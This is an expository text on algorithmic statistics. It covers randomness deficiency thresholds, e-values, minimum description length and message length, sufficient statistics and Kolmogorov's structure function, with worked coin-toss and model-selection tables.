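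The language of the description matters more. In a thought experiment by Gurevich and Passmore, Donna, the wife of the lottery's president, holds three of the ten million tickets and wins, which is 21.7 bits of surprise. A universal machine has no built-in information about marriages, so picking Donna out from four million participants takes about 22 bits, and the deficiency vanishes. Gurevich and Passmore propose describing events in a small logical vocabulary made for the case, with terms such as "close relative of the president" and "close friend of the president". If twenty such people hold three tickets each, the chance that one of them wins is 6 in a million, or 17.3 bits, and the description takes only a few symbols. They warn against a rich vocabulary because it would give too many other winners short descriptions.

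### What a value of α buys

When the model is right, an outcome's deficiency reaches α with probability at most 2^−α, as proved earlier by averaging 2^d(x|p). The table applies this bound to three thresholds. Its last column shows how a higher threshold delays detection of a biased coin. It assumes that the coin lands heads in 60% of tosses and that the observer has a code suited to that bias, which saves an average of 0.029 bits per toss compared with the fair-coin code.

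| α | False alarms per outcome, at most | Average number in 1,000 outcomes, at most | Chance of at least one in 1,000 independent outcomes, at most | Tosses before the average saving reaches α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31 | almost 100% | 172 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.98 | 62% | 344 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 688 |

Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, converts the usual significance levels into bits. The 5% level corresponds to 4.3 bits and the 1% level to 6.6. Physicists require 8.4 bits to claim evidence for a particle and 21.7 to claim a discovery.

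A high threshold can also make an alarm impossible. Under the fair-coin model, the deficiency of n tosses cannot exceed n bits, since no description has a negative length, so with α = 20, twenty heads in a row would never count as surprising. A single draw of six numbers from 45 carries 23 bits. At this threshold, only a draw with a description shorter than three bits could set off the alarm, and no draw has a description that short in any realistic language.

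### Spending an error budget over many tests

With α = 10, an observer who checks 1,000 outcomes has to allow for about one false alarm. If she wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in the whole series, she can divide the 1% equally among the tests. Each test is then allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, which requires a threshold of about 16.6 bits. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

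Equal shares require knowing the number of tests in advance. Someone who expects to keep testing indefinitely can give the i-th test a share of 1/(i(i + 1)), since these fractions add up to 1. The threshold for the i-th test is then α + log(i(i + 1)). With α = 10, the threshold is 11 bits for the first test and about 30 for the thousandth, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,024. Kreinovich and colleagues' cut-off also divides up the allowed chance of a false alarm, but each event's share depends on its description instead of when it is tested.

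Without a budget, repeated testing produces false discoveries. At the 5% level, twenty independent tests of correct hypotheses have a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. Kreinovich and colleagues observe that twenty honest researchers who run one test each cause the same problem as one p-hacker who runs twenty and reports the best. (They describe the 5% as the chance of keeping a false hypothesis, but it is the chance of rejecting a true one.) They expect complexity-based cut-offs to help, because anyone who keeps trying new hypotheses will use up the simple ones and then face stricter cut-offs. This holds only if the researchers agree on a description language before they see the data, since otherwise each can choose a language in which the pattern he found has a short description.

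Cournot had already criticised p-hacking in the analysis of census figures in 1843. He concluded that whether an observed difference means anything is ultimately a matter of "philosophical" probability, which he thought could not be expressed as a number.

### Evidence that accumulates

Testing outcomes one at a time also misses evidence that builds up over several days. If α is 10 and every day's data have a deficiency of 9 bits, the alarm never goes off, although a correct model would produce even two such days in a row with probability at most 1 in 262,144. The observer should add up the evidence across days, which is easier because 2^d(x|p) is an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

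Statisticians have studied e-values as a separate subject only since about 2020, but Potapov and Kalnishkan (2026), in *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes*, trace them to the randomness tests of Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's. The more familiar p-value is usually the probability, under the hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Its defining property is that, for every a between 0 and 1, it has a probability of at most a of being a or less. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026) matches each with a version of randomness deficiency. Martin-Löf's version is a universal p-value on a logarithmic scale, and the version based on averages is a universal e-value.

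The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, by Markov's inequality, but the reciprocal of a p-value is not in general an e-value. For example, if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p is infinite. One valid conversion is 1/(2√p), but it loses much of the evidence when p is small. It turns a p-value of 1/1,024, or ten bits, into an e-value of 16, or four bits.

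Even an e-value designed for the problem tends to be more cautious than a p-value. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The probability of 60 or more heads from a fair coin is 2.8%. The likelihood ratio between a 60:40 coin and a fair one is an e-value against fairness, and here it is 7.5. This guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1 in 7.5, or 13%.

In return, e-values can be multiplied as data arrive. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain this as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes all her money on each new outcome. The bets may depend on everything she has seen so far, but if the hypothesis is true, their average payout per dollar, given the past, must be at most one dollar. Under the hypothesis, her average wealth when she stops is therefore at most one dollar, whatever stopping rule she uses,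 and by Ville's inequality the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/a dollars is at most a.

In bits, this means that if each deficiency is computed with the earlier outcomes supplied to both the model and the program, the probability that the running total ever reaches α is at most 2^−α. The observer can therefore check as often as she likes without raising the threshold. The fixed overhead in each program would exceed the saving on a single coin toss, so she would have to use long blocks of data, or bet with an explicit rival model instead of shortest programs.

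The condition "given the past" is essential. An observer who instead recomputes the deficiency of the whole record after each toss, and stops when she likes the result, can reject any fair coin. She tosses it 20 times, writes a 1 in front of the results and reads the 21 digits as a binary number n, which lies between about one and two million. She then keeps tossing until she has n results. A program that receives n as input can read the first 20 tosses off it and needs to contain only the other n − 20. The deficiency is therefore always at least 20 bits, less a constant, and she can make it as large as she wants by starting with more tosses. The bound holds for each n fixed in advance, but here n depends on the first 20 tosses.

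P-values are even more fragile in this respect. Chugg and colleagues describe a clinical trial with 50 patients and a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.1, which leads the manager to enroll 30 more. Neither pooling the data nor combining the p-values by standard methods now gives a valid result, because the second batch was collected only because of the first result. If the original p-value was exact, it becomes invalid even if the manager stops at 50, as long as he would have continued after some other result. Researchers who had computed an e-value for each batch could still multiply the two to get a valid result. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends e-values because the evidence stays interpretable however many times the investigators have looked at the data.

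Multiplication fails when the e-values come from overlapping data. Suppose a bet pays 1,024 dollars with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If two laboratories analyse the same data and multiply their results, the product is over a million with the same probability, so its average is 1,024 instead of 1. They can average their e-values instead, which is valid under any form of dependence. The average of 1,000 e-values is at most ten bits below the largest, so if one data stream out of 1,000 has a deficiency of 30 bits, the average still has about 20.

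A small e-value is not evidence for the hypothesis, because the gambler may have bet badly or not at all. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't show what is true instead. Chugg and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary programs such as zip substantially compressed the output of standard random number generators. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value against fair coin tosses, so the compression is evidence that the output doesn't behave like fair coin tosses, but it doesn't show how the generators work.

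### Where the threshold gets its authority

The bound of 2^−α holds for every universal machine, because its proof needs only the Kraft inequality, but the choice of machine determines which outcomes set off the alarm. If one machine's shortest programs all contain 400 superfluous bits, it raises no more false alarms than any other, but it misses every pattern that saves less than 400 + α bits. Levin, who wanted to use complexity in exponents like this one, said that a practically acceptable constant could be only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues mention a universal program by John Tromp that takes just 425 bits. For ordinary programming languages, they suggest by a rough analogy with old compilers that the constants lie between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. They see no practical hope of a court using a specific complexity function as its standard of statistical proof. As a speculative alternative,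 they mention the probabilities that large language models assign, but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

Kreinovich objected in 2009 that a physical concept such as randomness should not depend on a choice between Fortran, Java and C. In the 2025 overview, he and his colleagues leave it to physics to find the right version of K, but describe no experiment that could do so. Their motive is that physicists call some events strictly impossible. They say that a person may win the lottery, but the random motion of molecules will never lift anyone into the air, however long we wait. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) asks whether the cut-off in such views is supposed to be a constant of nature.

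The error budget suggests that the exact threshold often doesn't matter. Checking everyone alive once a second for the age of the universe would take about 3.5 × 10^27 tests, which adds only 92 bits to the threshold. A human body contains more than 10^27 molecules, and if each has an even chance of moving upwards, all of them doing so at once carries more than 10^27 bits of surprise. This exceeds any threshold that anyone would consider. For a lottery or a clinical trial, the margin is much smaller, and the exact value of α matters.

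Some philosophers of physics treat typicality as more basic than probability. On their view, saying that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads means that about half of the tosses are heads in the vast majority of possible long runs. The law of large numbers cannot justify the threshold, because it shows only that large deviations are improbable, and one still needs Cournot's principle to conclude that they will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) reports that the mathematician Paul Lévy accordingly held that the principle is the only connection between probability and reality. For those who follow him, the threshold rests on a postulate that gives probabilities their meaning and that no theorem could establish.

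Critics ask where the measure behind "the vast majority" comes from, since a set of cases that is negligible under one measure may be large under another. Hemmo and Shenker raise this question for deterministic theories in physics, and argue that in such theories probability, rather than typicality, may sometimes have explanatory value. The objection is serious for anyone who uses typicality to explain why the world behaves as it does. It is less serious for a surprise threshold, where the measure is the hypothesis under test and the observer uses it only to work out what would count against that hypothesis.

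Even if the postulate is sound, it does not say whether α should be 10 or 20. Borel wanted to determine which probabilities are negligible "under certain circumstances", and Gurevich and Passmore assume that each field has an agreed threshold, which may differ between "preponderance of evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" and may change with experience. A simple calculation shows what such an agreement has to weigh. Since 2^d(x|p) is, up to a constant factor, the weight of evidence against p and in favour of a mixture of all computable sources, an observer who wants to minimise her expected loss should raise the alarm when the deficiency exceeds

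α = log(odds on p beforehand) + log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If she gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the lottery is fair and considers both errors equally bad, α is about 10. If a false accusation is 100 times worse than an undetected fraud, α rises to 16.6. If an engineer gives the same odds that a reactor's pressure sensor is working, but considers a missed fault 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary inspection, the two terms cancel and α is zero.

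## Choosing a model by the shortest two-part description

An alarm gives the observer a reason to doubt her model but doesn't provide a better one. Finding a model for which the data are typical is not enough, because every outcome x is typical of the point mass on x, which gives x probability 1 and everything else probability 0. The code for this measure uses −log 1 = 0 bits to describe x, so the randomness deficiency cannot exceed zero. After a hundred coin tosses, choosing the point mass means claiming that the observed sequence was certain to occur, and any other sequence would have had a point mass that fit it equally well. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the model reproduces the accidents of the data along with their regularities.

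### Charging for the model

Algorithmic statistics solves this by also counting the bits needed to state the model. A two-part description gives a program for p, then x in the code suited to p, so its length is K(p) − log p(x). For the point mass on x, the data part is empty, but the model part takes about K(x) bits because a program that specifies this model must also specify x.

No two-part description can be much shorter than the shortest description of any kind. To prove this, take the shortest program for p and append the codeword for x under p. In front of both, put a fixed routine that runs the program, works out the code, decodes the codeword and prints x. The pieces need no separators, because both come from prefix codes. The whole string is a program for x, so it is at least as long as the shortest one:

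K(x) ≤ K(p) − log p(x) + O(1).

The constant covers the fixed routine and the rounding of the codeword to whole bits. Vereshchagin and Shen call the gap between the two sides the optimality deficiency,

δ(x, p) = K(p) − log p(x) − K(x),

and a model is optimal for x if this gap is negligible.

Optimality is a stricter requirement than typicality. Since K(x) is at most K(p) + K(x|p) plus a constant, the randomness deficiency exceeds the optimality deficiency by at most a constant. Data are therefore typical of any model that is optimal for them. But data can also be typical of a model that isn't optimal, because the model may contain information unrelated to the data. Up to logarithmic terms, the optimality deficiency exceeds the randomness deficiency by K(p|x), the number of bits needed to specify the model given the data.

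The table adapts examples by Vereshchagin and Shen to a string x of 1,000 irregular bits followed by 1,000 zeros. Each model spreads its probability evenly over a set of strings. The figures are in bits and leave out the few bits needed to state lengths such as 1,000.

| Strings to which the model gives equal probability | Model part | Data part | Total | Randomness deficiency | Optimality deficiency |
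|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that end in 1,000 zeros | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Those that end in 1,000 zeros, except one irregular string unrelated to x | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Those that end in 1,000 zeros and share the first 500 bits of x | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

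Excluding one unrelated string hardly changes the probability of x, so x remains typical, but the model part now needs 1,000 bits to specify which string is missing.

### What prevents overfitting

Maguire and colleagues combined these ideas into a rule in 2014. Consider the models for which x is typical at the surprise threshold α and for which

K(x) = K(p) − log p(x) ± O(1),

and choose the one with the shortest program. They present the equality as the safeguard against overfitting. But the point mass on x satisfies the equality too, as the last row of the table shows, and so does the model that copies the first 500 bits of x. What excludes them is the demand for the shortest program. Only the set of all strings that end in 1,000 zeros has no deficiency and almost no model part.

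The equality guards against the opposite mistake. Without it, the rule would always choose the model with the shortest program. That would be a trivial model, such as the one that treats all strings of 2,000 bits alike, and it would leave the zeros unexplained. Vitányi (2003), in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions*, says that such a set "underfits", because it represents only one property of the data, their length. The typicality condition adds almost nothing, since the equality already implies it once α is larger than the constants involved.

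### The minimal sufficient statistic

The simplest model whose optimality deficiency is negligible is called the minimal sufficient statistic of x, though strictly the term refers to the shortest program for that model. The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted a statistic to summarise "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". The model part of the description should contain the regularities in x, and the data part only noise. In Vitányi's example of a series of astronomical observations, the law of gravity belongs in the model part and the particular settings of the observations in the data part.

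Fisher's notion of sufficiency concerns a whole family of models, while the algorithmic one concerns a single set of data. For coins of unknown bias, the number of heads is always sufficient in Fisher's sense, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. Gács and colleagues point out that the number of heads is not sufficient in the algorithmic sense for the sequence 1010...10. Under the model "half of the tosses are heads", it takes nearly n bits to pick out this sequence of n tosses, but a program of constant length can print it when given n. The sequence therefore has no sufficient statistic among models that fix only the number of heads.

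The definition also depends on what counts as stating a model. For example, a short program that contains k can list all strings with complexity at most k, although nobody can tell when the list is complete. The list has about 2^(k−K(k)) members, so a position in it takes k − K(k) bits, and the program and position together take k bits. If this program counted as stating the model, the set of listed strings would be a minimal sufficient statistic for every string of complexity k, but would describe only their complexity. A long run of the digits of π would then have the same model as many short irregular strings.

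To exclude such models, the theory requires a program that prints the complete list and stops or, for a probability measure, one that computes each probability to any desired precision. The set then needs a long program. The first string missing from the complete list can be computed from the list and has a complexity above k, so the list must have a complexity of about k or more.

### A hundred tosses of a coin

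We can apply the rule by hand if we use ordinary codes instead of shortest programs. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. The fair-coin code takes 100 bits for any result. A richer description first states the number of heads, which takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits because there are 101 possibilities. It then gives the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads. For 70 heads, the list has about 2.9 × 10^25 entries, so the position takes 84.6 bits and the total is 91.3 bits. For 60 heads, the list has about 1.4 × 10^28 entries, so the position takes 93.5 bits and the total is 100.1 bits. We should therefore choose the richer model if there are 70 heads, but keep the fair-coin model if there are 60.

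| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair-coin code | Stating the number of heads | Stating which sequence | Total for the richer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 6.7 | 96.3 | 103.0 |
| 60 | 100 | 6.7 | 93.5 | 100.1 |
| 61 | 100 | 6.7 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 6.7 | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

The richer model always has the shorter data part. Even with exactly 50 heads, its data part takes 96.3 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin. But the richer model also needs 6.7 bits to state the number of heads, so the fair coin has the shorter total description whenever there are 40 to 60 heads.

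In 100 tosses, the richer model first gives the shorter description at 61 heads, which is also where a two-sided significance test at the 5% level first rejects fairness. But in 10,000 tosses, the test rejects fairness at about 5,100 heads, while the richer model's description becomes shorter only at about 5,150, because stating the number of heads takes more bits when there are more tosses.

The calculation leaves out several small additions to the description lengths. Some cancel because both descriptions must state the number of tosses and use a bit to show which kind of description follows. Rounding up to whole bits gives 92 and 101 instead of 91.3 and 100.1, which doesn't change which description is shorter in either case. The length of the decoding program matters more. Turning a position in a list into a sequence requires a longer program than copying out the tosses, and the difference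 could easily exceed the 8.7 bits that the richer model saves at 70 heads. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the saving is about 114 bits, and it grows in proportion to the number of tosses, so it eventually exceeds any fixed difference in program length.

The same weakness affects the "±O(1)" in the 2014 rule. If the constant allows nine bits, the fair coin counts as optimal for 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the rule selects it because it is the simpler model. Vitányi and Li's version of the principle avoids this by minimising the total length and using simplicity only to break ties.

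Vitányi and Li also apply the principle to fitting a curve through n points, all but one of which lie exactly on a parabola. If each number takes d bits, the parabola costs 3d bits for its three coefficients and 2d for the exception. A straight line through two of the points costs 2d bits, plus d for each of the other n − 2 points. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point but has n coefficients, which cost nd bits. With ten points and ten bits per number, the totals are 50 bits for the parabola and 100 for each of the others. (Charging 2d bits for each of the line's exceptions, as for the parabola's, would only make the line worse.)

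The data part of a two-part description must encode all the data, not only the exceptions to the model. Suppose someone tries to learn English grammar from the Oxford English Dictionary, which contains only correct examples. A grammar that permits every string of letters has a very short description and no exceptions, so it would win if only the exceptions were counted. It loses when all the data are encoded, because picking out the actual sentences from all possible strings takes a great many bits.

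### Description length as Bayes's rule

The total length has a second interpretation. Taking negative logarithms on both sides of Bayes's rule gives

−log P(H|D) = −log P(H) − log P(D|H) + log P(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis minimises −log P(H) − log P(D|H). This sum is the length of a two-part description in which the model part uses a code suited to the prior. Any prior therefore defines code lengths for models, and any prefix code for models defines a prior, up to a constant factor. Setting −log P(p) equal to K(p) gives the prior 2^−K(p), under which each additional bit in the shortest program for a model halves that model's prior probability.

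In the coin example, suppose the statistician gives the fair coin a prior probability of one half and divides the other half equally among the 101 possible numbers of heads. The prior odds of the model "70 heads" relative to the fair coin are then 1 to 101. A sequence with 70 heads is about 43,000 times more probable under that model, so the odds become 427 to 1 in its favour. A sequence with 60 heads is only 92 times more probable under the model "60 heads", so the fair coin remains slightly more probable.

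Treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives the same totals. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) shows that under this prior, every number of heads from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). For 100 tosses, describing the number of heads again takes 6.7 bits.

Vitányi and Li describe the change as replacing an unknown prior, which depends on the phenomenon under study, with a fixed one that depends only on how the hypotheses are coded. This removes the need to know the prior, but when the data are short, the choice of model depends on the programming language, as K does. The derivation also does not show that simpler models are more likely to be true.

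### The Fundamental Inequality

Vitányi and Li replace the code length of the data, −log P(D|H), with K(D|H), the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given the hypothesis. Their method, which they call ideal MDL, selects the hypothesis that minimises K(H) + K(D|H).

Without a further condition, this substitution can leave ideal MDL unable to choose between a good hypothesis and a bad one. Suppose that a coin lands on 0 in each of 1,000 tosses. The fair-coin code takes 1,000 bits, but a program that receives the fair-coin hypothesis can ignore it and print 1,000 zeros, which takes about 17 bits plus a constant. The hypothesis that the coin always lands on 0 does no better, so ideal MDL cannot choose between the two. For any data D, a trivial hypothesis that contains no information about D and the point mass on D both reach the minimum, K(D), up to a constant.

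What Vitányi and Li call the Fundamental Inequality gives the conditions under which the substitution is safe. If the data D are typical of the hypothesis H, and H is itself typical of the prior P, then

K(D|H) + K(H) − s ≤ −log P(D|H) − log P(H) ≤ K(D|H) + K(H),

where s is the number of bits it takes to describe the prior and the distribution that H gives to the data. Bayes's rule minimises the expression in the middle, and ideal MDL minimises K(D|H) + K(H). Conversely, if the two agree up to a constant, both typicality conditions hold.

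The thousand zeros violate the condition on the data because they are not typical of a fair coin. Suppose the coin was fair and the run was a fluke. Someone with a strong enough prior in favour of fairness would still correctly conclude by Bayes's rule that the coin is fair, while MDL would select the coin that always lands on 0. Vitányi defends the MDL answer. He argues that a good method of inference should look for a cause of which the data are typical, and so should conclude from an unbroken run of heads that the coin is heavily biased, whatever the true cause.

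The condition on the hypothesis excludes priors that conflict with simplicity. Suppose a prior assigns equal probability to 2^1000 hypotheses, each written as a string of 1,000 bits. The hypothesis written as 1,000 zeros has a prior code length of 1,000 bits, although its shortest program has about 17 bits plus a constant. Ideal MDL would give it an advantage of more than 900 bits over most other hypotheses, while Bayes's rule would give it none. The prior 2^−K(H) avoids this conflict because every hypothesis is typical of it.

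Vitányi and Li therefore allow only admissible hypotheses, those that meet both conditions. They prove that, among these, the hypothesis that ideal MDL selects has at least 2^−s times the posterior probability of the one that Bayes's rule selects. If s is ten bits, the MDL hypothesis may be up to about a thousand times less probable. They also concede that the two methods can diverge when the distributions are complex.

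This bound can be tightened, because K(D|H) never exceeds −log P(D|H) by more than a constant, a fact that Vitányi and Li use to prove another theorem. With typical data and the prior 2^−K(H), the two sums therefore agree up to a constant. Ideal MDL needs the restriction to typical data to get this result, but the 2014 rule hardly needs it because it keeps −log p(x) as the description length of the data, which is already large for a model that fits badly.

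### Rissanen's MDL and Wallace's minimum message length

Statisticians who apply these ideas belong to two schools, and Grünwald (2013), in *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling*, finds subtle differences in their philosophy and formulas. Wallace's minimum message length (MML) is openly Bayesian. The statistician's own prior determines the length of a model's description, the message always has two parts, and the aim is to minimise its average length over the data that prior predicts. According to *Computational Mechanics*, Rissanen did not regard the distribution over models as a Bayesian prior. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that later minimum description length (MDL) codes minimise the worst-case excess in code length over the best-fitting model in a class, and need not have two parts. MML selects parameter values along with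 the type of model, whereas MDL originally aimed to find only the best class of models. In practice, the results are often similar.

MML also has to settle how precisely a message should state a parameter. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) notes that the two-part form does not by itself determine which values are available or which data go with each value. In the strict version of MML, the statistician draws up the list of values in advance so that the average message is as short as possible. Makalic and Schmidt work this out for the number of heads in ten tosses when every bias is equally likely. The best code uses only four estimates of the bias: 0 for no heads, 0.25 for one to four heads, 0.7 for five to nine, and 1 for ten. Its messages average 3.65 bits. A code with a single estimate of 0.5 averages 5.01 bits, and one with a separate estimate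 for each of the eleven results averages 4.92. (The paper prints 9.84 for this last figure, but its formula gives 4.92.)

Five heads in ten tosses thus give an estimate of 0.7. By symmetry, the mirror-image code is equally short, but it gives an estimate of 0.3 for the same five heads.

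## What the shortest description guarantees, and data that no simple model explains

Suppose several scientists propose models for the same data x, and each supplies a program that prints the model. Vereshchagin and Shen use this competition to compare two ways of judging a model, by the length of its two-part description of x and by whether x is typical of it. Anyone can easily check the length by running the program, counting its bits and adding the code length of x under the model.

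Typicality is much harder to establish. Suppose a string consists of 1,000 irregular bits followed by 1,000 zeros, and a scientist proposes the model that gives equal probability to every string of that length ending in 1,000 zeros. If someone notices that the irregular bits are the first 1,000 binary digits of π, they can write a short program that prints them, which proves that the randomness deficiency is close to 1,000 bits. If nobody finds such a pattern, the scientist still can't prove that the deficiency is small. She would have to show that no short program prints the bits, and a short program that has been running for years might still print them.

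She can offer a partial guarantee, though. The randomness deficiency exceeds the optimality deficiency (the length of the two-part description minus K(x)) by at most a constant, so

d(x|p) ≤ length of the two-part description − K(x) + O(1).

Nobody knows K(x), but it is the same for all the proposals, so each bit a scientist cuts from her description lowers the upper limit on her model's deficiency by one bit.

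### Why a short description implies a good fit

An upper limit alone does not rule out that a model with a longer description fits better. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection*, proved that among all models within any given complexity limit, the one that gives the shortest two-part description also has nearly the smallest randomness deficiency. For data of n bits, this holds up to a term of order log n.

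Most of this theory uses finite sets as models. A set A stands for the model that gives each of its |A| members the same probability, so the data part of the description takes log |A| bits. For strings of a known length n, replacing a general probability measure with a set changes the deficiencies by at most a term of order log n.

The difficult case is a model that fits well but has a needlessly long description. For an irregular string x of 1,000 bits, one such model is the earlier example, the set of all 1,000-bit strings except a single unrelated one. The string x is typical of this set, but specifying the missing string adds about 1,000 unnecessary bits to the description.

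This model's many equivalents show that it contains superfluous information. Any of the 2^1000 − 1 strings other than x could have been the missing one, and each choice gives a set that contains x and has about the same size. Every model with superfluous information has many such equivalents. The gap between the two deficiencies is K(A|x), up to logarithmic terms. Given x, a program can list all the sets that contain x and have at most a certain complexity and size. If the list were short, a position in it would be a short description of A. So if K(A|x) is k bits, x must belong to about 2^k such sets.

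Vereshchagin and Shen prove by counting that a string with so many models also has a simpler model. They consider all sets that have a complexity of at most i bits and at most 2^j members.

1. There are at most 2^i such sets, because there are at most 2^i self-delimiting programs of up to i bits. Counted with repetitions, they have at most 2^(i+j) members.
2. Call a string rich if it belongs to at least 2^k of the sets, and half-rich if it belongs to at least half that many. At most 2^(i+j−k+1) strings are half-rich.
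3. A program runs through the sets as they appear. Whenever a new string becomes rich, the program prints a batch of all the half-rich strings that it has not yet printed.
4. After each batch, every unprinted string is at least 2^(k−1) sets short of being rich. The program therefore prints at most 2^(i−k+1) batches.
5. Cutting the larger batches into pieces of at most 2^j strings gives at most 2^(i−k+2) pieces in total.

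Every rich string lies in one of these pieces. Each piece is no larger than the original set and can be specified by its number, which takes about i − k bits, so it is a model about k bits simpler than the original. In the example, k is about 1,000, and the proof replaces the set with the missing string by one that takes a few bits to specify.

In general, if the optimality deficiency of A exceeds its randomness deficiency by k bits, there is a model B about k bits simpler whose deficiencies are both at most about as large as the randomness deficiency of A. The proof builds B from scratch as a piece of a computer's output, so B may mean nothing to a scientist. Vereshchagin and Shen report that a more ingenious argument gives a similar result when only certain kinds of set are allowed as models, such as the set of all strings that differ from a given string in at most a fixed number of places.

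The guarantee applies to each individual string, whereas guarantees in classical statistics usually hold only on average or with high probability. But it is too coarse to show that data pass a surprise threshold of 10 or 20 bits. The error term is log n times an unspecified constant, and log n is already about 10 for 1,000 bits of data, so the error can easily be larger than the threshold.

### The structure function

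Kolmogorov's 1974 proposal for judging data describes the trade-off between the complexity of a model and its size. For data x, the structure function gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a complexity of at most i bits:

h_x(i) = the smallest value of log |A| among sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ i.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate a limit on i with the example of sending a picture of rain over a narrow channel. The sender can transmit that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. If the original picture is typical of the model, the receiver's version will serve just as well.

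Three rules constrain the function for a string of n bits, up to logarithmic terms. It starts at n or below, because the set of all n-bit strings takes almost no bits to specify. It reaches zero when i is K(x), because the model can then be the point mass on x. In between, it falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of complexity, because one bit can specify which half of a set contains x. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, calls this last rule the halving law. The function also never falls below the line K(x) − i, because a two-part description of x cannot be shorter than the shortest description of x. It first touches this line at the minimal sufficient statistic.

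The table shows the structure functions of three 2,000-bit strings, each with a complexity of 1,500. The first consists of 1,500 irregular bits and 500 zeros. The second starts with 1,000 bits of a peculiar kind, which have a complexity of 500 but no good model simpler than that, followed by 1,000 irregular bits. The third consists entirely of bits of this peculiar kind.

| Complexity allowed for the model (bits) | Irregular bits, then zeros | Peculiar half, then irregular half | Peculiar throughout |
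|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each level of complexity, the smallest possible deficiency is the complexity plus the size, minus 1,500 bits. The first string has a model with no deficiency even at the lowest level. The second has a deficiency of 500 bits until the model is complex enough to include the whole peculiar half. The third keeps a deficiency of 500 bits until the model specifies the string itself.

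Nearly every curve that satisfies the rules is the structure function of some string. Given such a curve t(i), we construct the string by first collecting, for each i, all sets of complexity at most i bits with at most 2^t(i) members. The sets for a given i together contain at most 2^(i+t(i)) strings. By the halving law, i + t(i) never exceeds n, so if we reduce the set sizes slightly, some n-bit string belongs to none of the collected sets. Let x be the first such string. By construction, no set that contains x lies below the curve.

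The curve is also attainable, up to a term of order log n plus the complexity of the curve. For each i, a program keeps a candidate set of the first 2^t(i) strings not yet covered, and replaces it only when all its members have been covered. This happens about 2^i times, so the last version, which contains x, can be identified by a number of about i bits.

Leonid Levin recalled that Kolmogorov had asked him how the function could behave, and that he had proved a result of this kind but did not publish it. Thomas Cover, who made the idea known among information theorists, recalled spending "many long hours" on Kolmogorov's motivation. Kolmogorov's focus on the size of the model was puzzling because the randomness deficiency seems the more natural measure of fit. The theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi justifies that focus by showing that minimising the size at each level of complexity also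 minimises the deficiency. This also helps with computation, because a program that runs forever can approximate the shortest two-part description from above. No program can approximate the smallest deficiency steadily from either side, because finding new models lowers the estimate and finding new patterns in the data raises it again.

### When a shorter code fits worse

Scientists have to work with the models they have found so far. Adriaans and Vitányi's *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* describes a search that runs all programs up to a given length in parallel and, among those that have printed a model for the data, keeps the one with the shortest total description. The total can shrink only finitely many times, so the search eventually reaches the best model and stays there. Nobody can tell when that has happened, and even someone who knew K(x) could not compute the minimal sufficient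 statistic.

A shorter description found along the way does not always fit the data better, as an example from grammar learning shows. Suppose the data are the 256 strings of ten bits that start with 0 and contain an even number of ones. The models are finite automata, simple machines that read a string bit by bit, move between a fixed number of states and then accept or reject it. Adriaans and Vitányi count about (2q + 4) log q bits for an automaton with q states, plus the bits needed to pick out the data from all the ten-bit strings it accepts. They compare a large automaton that lists the data one by one with a small one that checks only for an even number of ones. The table applies their formula to these two and to a third automaton that checks both properties. The deficiencies in the table leave out a constant.

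| Strings the automaton accepts | States | Total description (bits) | Randomness deficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 strings, stored as a branching tree | 769 | 14,800 | 0 |
| All strings with an even number of ones | 2 | 524 | 507 |
| Those that also start with 0 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

Replacing the tree with the two-state automaton shortens the description by more than 14,000 bits but makes the fit much worse. The tree accepts exactly the right strings, while the two-state automaton does not explain why all the data start with 0. If the data had been a random half of the strings with an even number of ones, the same replacement would not have worsened the fit.

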